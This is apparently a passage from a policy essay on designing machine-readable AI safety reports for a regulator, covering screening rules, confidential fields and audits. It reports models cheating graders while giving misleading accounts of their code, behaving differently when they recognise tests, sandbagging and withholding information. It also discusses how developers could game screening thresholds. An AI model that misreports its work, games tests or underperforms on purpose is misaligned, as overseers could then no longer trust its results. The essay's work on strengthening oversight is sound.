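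Such accounts can be convincing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports quick, tentative tests in which grading software marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The model's explanations were so plausible that peralice at first suspected a fault in the grading. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference was material.

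An accurate score can also reveal little about the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff noticed unwanted behaviour that their existing tests had not captured. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. Software that checked the original scores would have found nothing wrong, because the tests did not cover this behaviour.

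### Companies already write for software

Public companies have changed how they write because programs read their filings. Cao, Jiang and colleagues studied this in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (2020), using the SEC's download logs. They counted a visitor as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day, or if the logs identified it as a web crawler. According to their conference slides, the sample included 359,819 annual and quarterly reports from 2003 to 2016.

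They also scored how easily a program could process each report, averaging five measures such as how easily software could separate tables from text and extract the numbers. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the score was 0.24 standard deviations higher. Other downloads had no meaningful connection with the score. This is a correlation, and companies that attract many machines may differ in other ways. A change in 2011 provides stronger evidence.

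That year the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many investors built it into their programs. Afterwards, companies that expected many machine readers began to avoid the words on the list, but they did not avoid the negative words in an older Harvard dictionary in the same way. They also cut back on words from Loughran and McDonald's other lists, which cover uncertainty, lawsuits and degrees of confidence. Cao and colleagues added a second event in the version published in 2023, the release of the language model BERT in 2018, and it supported the same explanation.

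A company can do this without making a false statement. It can describe a lawsuit without using "claimant" or "tort", both of which are on the list of legal terms. Investors had reason to count such words because reports full of them were more often followed by trouble such as lawsuits or fraud. If companies avoid the words but not the trouble, the count predicts trouble less accurately. The SEC's screening of investment advisers, which counted negative financial words, could have the same weakness.

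### Should an agency publish its screening rules?

Cao and colleagues' findings are a reason to keep some rules secret, but an agency should publish its definitions and validation rules. A validation rule works as intended if Tarn learns from it that two release dates in its report conflict and corrects the error.

Rules that rank reports by suspicion are different because developers who knew them could avoid scrutiny. Suppose the agency looks more closely at any score within ten points of a danger threshold. If Tarn knew this, it could give its model fewer attempts at each exercise until the score fell from 55% to 49%. The agency would therefore have good reason to conceal the ten-point limit and change it from time to time.

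With only a dozen developers, the agency probably couldn't keep its screening rule secret for long. Each developer would get questions from the agency every year and could work out which entries had prompted them. Cao and colleagues also note that companies can observe or reverse-engineer an unpublished rule. A screen tested on old reports will therefore look more accurate than it will be once developers adapt to it, because those reports were written before anyone had a reason to adapt.

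The agency could limit the damage by choosing some reports at random for a full reading. Tarn could then never be sure that an ordinary-looking report would avoid one. The agency could also publish each ranking rule a few years after retiring it, so researchers could check how many honest reports it had flagged.

### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is developers' term for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can make an honestly reported score misleading, because the model may behave differently when people use it outside tests.

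*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were from tests. Given one random record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more likely to be from a test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The study measured whether models could recognise tests when asked, but not whether they behaved differently as a result.

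OpenAI compared behaviour directly in a study of six models from November 2026. The researchers measured how often the models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly comparable real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures:

| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Models' reasoning mentioned being tested | 57.0% to 83.7% of cases | 4.6% to 23.5% of cases |
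| Respect for warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use | Higher for all six models |

The models did worse in the test, although one might expect them to behave better when they think someone is watching. Many had misunderstood what the test was about. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

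Other evidence points the opposite way. On one task in peralice's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when told in one sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained o3 to stop withholding or distorting information. The rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that the model may also have become better at recognising the tests.

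A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which developers call *sandbagging*. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 risk report. The company adds that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and others in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before. In OpenAI's study, models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking models, but less useful for judging one against a fixed limit. Tarn's 60% threshold is such a limit, so a ten-point distortion in either direction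 could reverse the conclusion, even if every developer's score were equally distorted.

A form can at least record this problem if developers enter how often the model seemed to recognise the test, how they measured this, and how much its behaviour changed. The method matters because, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from experiments on 37 open models, safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. The outcome field also needs a "no valid result" option, since an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

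### Which fields should stay confidential?

Some details that would help an official check a report would also help attackers and competitors. An attacker could use a list of the methods that got past a model's safeguards, or the questions from a weapons test. A competitor could copy the prompts and tools that made a model perform well, and an attacker could use them to get better performance from a stolen model.

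Publishing dates, version numbers and the evaluator's name carries little risk. Scores are harder to decide on, because criminals could use a high hacking score to choose which model to try, but that score is also what the public most needs to know. Developers already publish many such scores.

Under STREAM, an independent body can vouch for details that are too hazardous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues also show how to redact part of an answer. In an invented bioweapons question, they black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but still disclose that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

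A tagged report could combine the confidential filing and the public one. Tarn would complete a single record and mark each field as public, partly public or confidential, and software would produce the public version:

| Field | The agency receives | The public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, date and evaluator | Full entries | Full entries |
| Score and danger threshold | 55% and 60% | 55% and 60% |
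| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Prompts and tools | Full description | "Withheld: trade secret" |
| Attempts that got past the safeguards | A log of each attempt | The number of attempts |
| Unpublished exercises | A code and a result for each | "Withheld: security", with an independent body's statement |

A withheld entry would remain visible as a gap. The agency could also publish a hash of the full record, so that an auditor who later obtained the record could confirm that nobody had changed it since Tarn filed it. The hashed record should include a long random string. Otherwise, an outsider who knew most of the entries could work out the rest by trying possible values until the hash matched.

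This arrangement weakens outside scrutiny. A researcher who doesn't know the prompts and tools can't repeat Tarn's test, and has to trust that the agency's staff are competent and that the independent body is really independent. Developers also have an incentive to call embarrassing information a trade secret.

That conflict has already come up with outside evaluators. METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier reviews, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

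Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. One person with knowledge of past dealings said that what companies consider intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

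A form could require the evaluator, not the developer, to enter in every case how many passages the developer had removed and whether any of them affected the conclusions. Readers would still not know what the passages contained, but they could see when an evaluator thought the public version was misleading.

### Do fixed fields encourage box-ticking?

Critics of fixed forms worry that developers will do only the minimum needed to fill in each box. Tarn could get full marks for describing an easy test perfectly, as it could under STREAM, and filling in the form might leave its staff less time to look for risks nobody had listed.

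Supporters can reply that prose makes evasion easier. A developer can leave the number of test runs out of a 200-page system card without anyone noticing, but an empty field in a machine-readable report is obvious. Common fields would also give developers less freedom to choose which facts to report. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a related problem in outside reviews, where the lack of uniform rules leaves evaluators in a lopsided power dynamic with the companies they assess.

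The European database of content moderation decisions shows that public reporting can expose evasion, but that exposure achieves little if nobody acts on it. Researchers could easily see the empty language fields and X's implausible entries, yet X was still making the same entries two years later.

Vaguely worded fields also make it easier for developers to comply superficially. A developer can answer "Did you test the model adequately?" with a tick, but has to answer "How many attempts did the safeguards block?" with a number that someone can compare with a log. To try to prevent superficial compliance, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions about how a developer designed a test with specific ones, such as whether someone had independently reviewed the answer key.

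Some of their criteria would be uncomfortable to answer dishonestly. Developers have to report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. An answer of two days would suggest that the interpretation was rushed. A developer could still write "no disagreements" when there had been some, but a former employee could contradict such a specific false statement.

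Fixed fields seem better than prose alone if they collect facts and leave room for the developer's argument, but they are a poor substitute for reading that argument.

### What a screen needs behind it

An official needs Tarn's logs to catch the change from 26 solved exercises to 22. She could pick ten exercises at random and compare the recorded results with what the model did, without reading all 400 attempts. Tarn could alter the logs too, so the agency could require it to file a hash of them on the day of the test, before managers decide how to present the result. Records of computer use might reveal extra runs that Tarn left out.

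Access of this kind is practical. The Straits Times reported that during the review in July and August, researchers from METR and Redwood could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some of its technical staff. OpenAI protected its secrets by accompanying the researchers and giving them devices that never left the premises.

If a poor test produces a score that is reported truthfully, logs would only confirm the score. The official therefore needs the power to ask Tarn why it thinks its practice computers resemble a real network, how the model appeared to interpret the test, and whether anything has happened in real use that the test did not predict. Tarn may not know the answers, so the official should also be able to ask for someone else to run another test.

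Finally, developers need a reason not to lie in their answers. The published version of Cao and colleagues' research offers some indirect evidence that legal risk matters, since companies toned down negative language for machine readers more when they faced less litigation risk. The state laws already prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an agency would find it easier to prove that a specific number was false than that a paragraph was misleading.

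A false entry should carry a higher penalty than an honest "not measured", or developers will be tempted to invent figures. Some fields still have to be compulsory, or developers will leave the difficult ones blank. The laws' exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements should protect a company that makes an ordinary mistake. A company that let a model write the test results and never checked them against the logs should find it much harder to claim the exemption.
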